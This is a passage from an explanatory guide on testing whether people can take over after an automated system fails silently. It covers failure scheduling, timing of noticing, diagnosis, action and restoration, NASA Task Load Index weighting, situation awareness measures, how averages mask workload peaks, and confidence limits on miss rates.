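2. Keep 80–90% of the runs normal. In a test of 20 runs, two to four would contain an event. The normal runs also show how each person usually works, so a tester can check that someone was doing the job properly just before the failure.
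3. Let the system work for at least half an hour before it fails, and give people their usual other tasks.
4. Inject the failure without warning, at a time that differs from person to person.
5. Record how long the person takes to notice, to diagnose, to act and to restore normal work.
6. Save the most disruptive failure for the last run, because it changes how people behave afterwards.

The half hour in step 3 matters even when there is only one failure to find. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), people watched for one failure during a 30-minute session. Among people who were also steering and managing fuel in a flight simulation, and among those doing a simple watching task, more detected a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the simulated engines detected it equally well in both periods.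 A test that puts the failure early, or removes the other work, can make a system look safer than it is.

### Four times to record

*Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) divides the handling of an unexpected event into noticing, diagnosing and responding. The table adds a fourth step, restoring, and gives an observable signal for each step. Each step is timed from the start of the failure, even if the alarm sounds later or not at all.

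| Step | The clock stops when the person |
|---|---|
| Notice | Says something is wrong, or drops other work to look |
| Diagnose | Names the cause, or does something that makes sense only for that cause |
| Act | Makes the first deliberate input that would help |
| Restore | Has the process back within safe limits, has told those who need to know, and has resumed the interrupted work |

Measuring the times for noticing, diagnosis and action separately shows what to fix. Slow noticing may call for an alarm, slow diagnosis for a better display, and slow action for practice. A single response time, like the one in the air traffic study by Griffiths and colleagues, doesn't show which step was slow. Some people will act before they have diagnosed anything, so testers also need to record the order of the steps.

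The results should always include the number of misses, because an average response time that leaves out people who never respond, as in some of the driving studies, is too short. Wickens and colleagues combined 35 flight-simulator studies but could analyse only how many events pilots missed, because most of the studies had too little data on response times.

### Asking people how hard it was

The most common way to measure workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. Hospitals, control rooms and classrooms also use it, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025). The questionnaire has six scales, each from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance (a high score means the person thinks they did badly), effort and frustration.

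The person also looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that added more to the load. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. The overall score is

sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

A nurse might give these answers after a pump failure:

| Scale | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 20 | 0 |
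| Temporal demand | 5 | 95 | 475 |
| Performance | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| Effort | 2 | 70 | 140 |
| Frustration | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Her score is 1,165 ÷ 15, or about 78. A plain average of the six ratings would be 62.5, because it gives physical demand as much weight as time pressure.

The index is quick to use, and NASA developed it through more than 40 experiments. But the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), from George Mason University, gives it only 38% on a checklist of good practice in questionnaire development. That rating criticizes how the index was developed and does not show that its workload scores are wrong.

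The main weakness of the NASA Task Load Index for testing takeovers is that it records only what the person experienced. A nurse who never noticed that a pump had stopped may report an easy shift, so a low score can accompany a complete failure to take over. The index also has no fatigue scale. NASA dropped the one in an earlier version as irrelevant to workload, but students in the air traffic study missed more conflicts when they were more tired than usual. Testers should therefore ask about fatigue separately.

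### Asking people what they know

Military buyers often require a new system to maintain or improve its users' situation awareness, but operational testers have no single standard way to measure it, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023). *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found 38 different tools for measuring it.

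The best-supported tool is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The tester freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and asks questions with right and wrong answers, covering all three levels of awareness. A nurse might have to give the patient's current blood pressure, judge whether the pump is delivering the dose it displays, and predict whether the pressure will reach the danger limit within five minutes.

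The 2026 review cites an analysis by Endsley of studies that froze a simulation to ask people questions. In 64 studies that used this technique as intended, it detected an expected difference in awareness 94% of the time. Asking questions while the simulation kept running did so only 64% of the time. The comparison assumes that the expected differences were real, and Endsley was assessing her own method. Reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb people, though Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in the 11 studies that checked.

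A freeze shows what a person knew at one moment, but during a takeover it also stops the response the tester wants to time. Testers can freeze the run for some participants just as the failure begins and let the others continue. The questions asked during a freeze can also give people hints. A nurse who has just answered a question about the pump's flow will probably check it more often, so the questions should cover the whole job.

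People's ratings of their own awareness are easier to collect but mostly do not match the results of these tests. They may instead reflect confidence, which can be very high even in someone who has missed a failure.

### Second tasks and bodily signals

A second task shows how much attention a person has left. The tester might ask the nurse to press a button whenever she hears a tone. If she usually responds in half a second but takes two seconds after the pump stops, she has less attention to spare. This gives a reading every few seconds without relying on her memory.

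Having nurses respond to tones as a second task adds work at the worst time, during the takeover itself. One nurse will ignore the tones and another will let the patient wait, so their scores are hard to compare. A call from another patient's room is a better second task because it is part of the job and shows what goes undone during a takeover.

Eye cameras, heart-rate monitors and electrodes that record brain activity do not interrupt the person being tested, but the 2026 review describes their limits. An eye camera shows where people looked, which is at most evidence that they perceived something, not that they understood it. Stress and emotion, not only workload, can affect bodily signals. Heart measures may not have time to stabilise in short tasks, which is a serious problem when the period of interest is two minutes long.

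Combining several signals may help to test whether a person can take over. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a thesis from the Université Bretagne Sud, proposes a way to classify an operator's mental workload from both bodily signals and behaviour. A takeover is a period of transition, and he lists such periods among the subjects that need further research.

The four times and the number of misses should be the main result because they show whether the person could do the job. The other measures don't show this, but they can help explain the result.

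### How averages hide the problem

Suppose a system works for 38 minutes, during which the team lead's workload is 40 out of 100. It then fails, and for two minutes the lead's workload is 95. The average over the session is

(38 × 40 + 2 × 95) ÷ 40 = 42.75

A score of 43 is close to the score for a session in which nothing happened. If three colleagues stay at 40 throughout, averaging the team's scores makes the difference even harder to see.

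| | 38 minutes before the failure | 2 minutes after | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 40 | 95 | 43 |
| Each colleague | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Team average | 40 | 54 | 41 |

People who rate a whole session do not do this arithmetic, and they may give the bad minutes extra weight. Even so, nobody can recover the 95 from a single rating. The efficiency score in the army study has this weakness because the soldiers rated their workload once per mission.

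Test reports should give separate workload results for each role and for the minutes after the failure. Testers can collect these ratings without interrupting anyone. The manual for NASA's Task Load Index suggests showing people a video of what they did and pausing it after each segment for a rating. In simulations of helicopter flight and supervisory control, ratings made this way agreed closely with the ratings people had given at the time.

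### Why the first failure matters most

A test can surprise a person with a system's first failure only once, because afterwards they expect another. Wickens and colleagues compared how often pilots missed two kinds of event visible through the cockpit window. Pilots missed 50% of truly surprising events, such as an aircraft on the runway on the last landing of an otherwise uneventful experiment. They missed 23% of events that were unexpected but less surprising, since something else had already gone wrong. The events came from different studies, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

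Surprise can also affect what people do after they notice a failure. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, surprised pilots can abandon procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind. The first failure also strongly influences how a person deals with the system afterward, which *Learning From the Slips of Others* calls the first failure effect. Later failures in a test therefore show how people respond once they are warier.

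In real use, a reliable system may fail once in several years of a person's work, so most failures will come as a surprise. The first failure in a test most resembles these, but it gives only one observation per person.

With so few observations, a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If each person has a chance p of missing the failure, the chance that 20 people all notice it is (1 − p)^20. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

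p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even if all 20 people in a test notice the failure, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

| People tested, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If 20 people each face a surprise failure and none misses it, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 14%. If one person misses it, the limit rises to about 22%. Giving each person five failures doesn't lower the limit for surprising failures, because only the first is a surprise. If no failures were missed, treating all 100 observations alike would wrongly put the limit at 3%.

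Comparing two designs takes more people than most testers can recruit. A tester needs nearly 50 people for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 50% and 23%.

Computer models can narrow down the designs before people try them. Wickens and colleagues used a model of where pilots look to predict how often they would miss an event. Its predictions were within 15 percentage points of the real miss rates in all six conditions they checked, with a correlation of .72, though they acknowledge that they chose the conditions after seeing the data. A model this accurate is good enough to reject a poor design early, but not to show that people can safely take over from a system.

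### Judging the result

A takeover has to finish before the harm begins. The tester can measure the time available by running the simulation with nobody stepping in. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* graded each failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. For the pump, the time available is the time until the patient's blood pressure becomes dangerous, minus the time a restarted drug takes to work.

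Tests should report the share of people who act within the time available, because the average can be within the limit even when some people fail. Suppose nurses have four minutes to take over, and 20 of them take an average of two minutes and forty seconds. If three of them take longer than four minutes, 15% of the takeovers have failed. With so few people tested, the true failure rate could be as high as about 34%.

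Testers should then repeat the test while the person in the core role is already busy. In Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, people with several tasks were worse at detecting a failure of the automation than at detecting engine faults while in manual control. The model by Wickens and colleagues predicts that pilots keeping their own distance from other traffic would miss 62% of surprising events outside the window, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure.

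Repeating the test requires new people, because the first group will no longer be surprised. The simplest design is to randomly assign people to face the failure in either a quiet period or a busy one. With only ten people in each group, the true miss rate in busy periods could plausibly be as high as 26% even if nobody in the busy group misses the failure. If busy leads fail the test, the organisation can repeat it with a deputy handling the failure, to find out whether that solves the problem before relying on it.

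### How these tests mislead

Several common shortcuts in testing make people look better prepared to take over than they are, and some choices of participants bias the results in unpredictable directions.

- People know a failure is coming. Anyone in a simulator suspects something, but a tester can avoid naming the failure or the day, and can ask afterwards whether people had expected it.
- Failures come too often. Repeating a few types of failure also gives people practice in dealing with them, so results from later runs should be kept apart from the first.
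- Students stand in for professionals. As the dispute over realistic simulators showed, a result from one group may not hold for the other.
- Today's professionals stand in for tomorrow's. Wickens and colleagues point out that the pilots available for a test may differ from those who will eventually use a new procedure. Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies here too, so an organisation should repeat the test as the staff who learned the job by hand retire.
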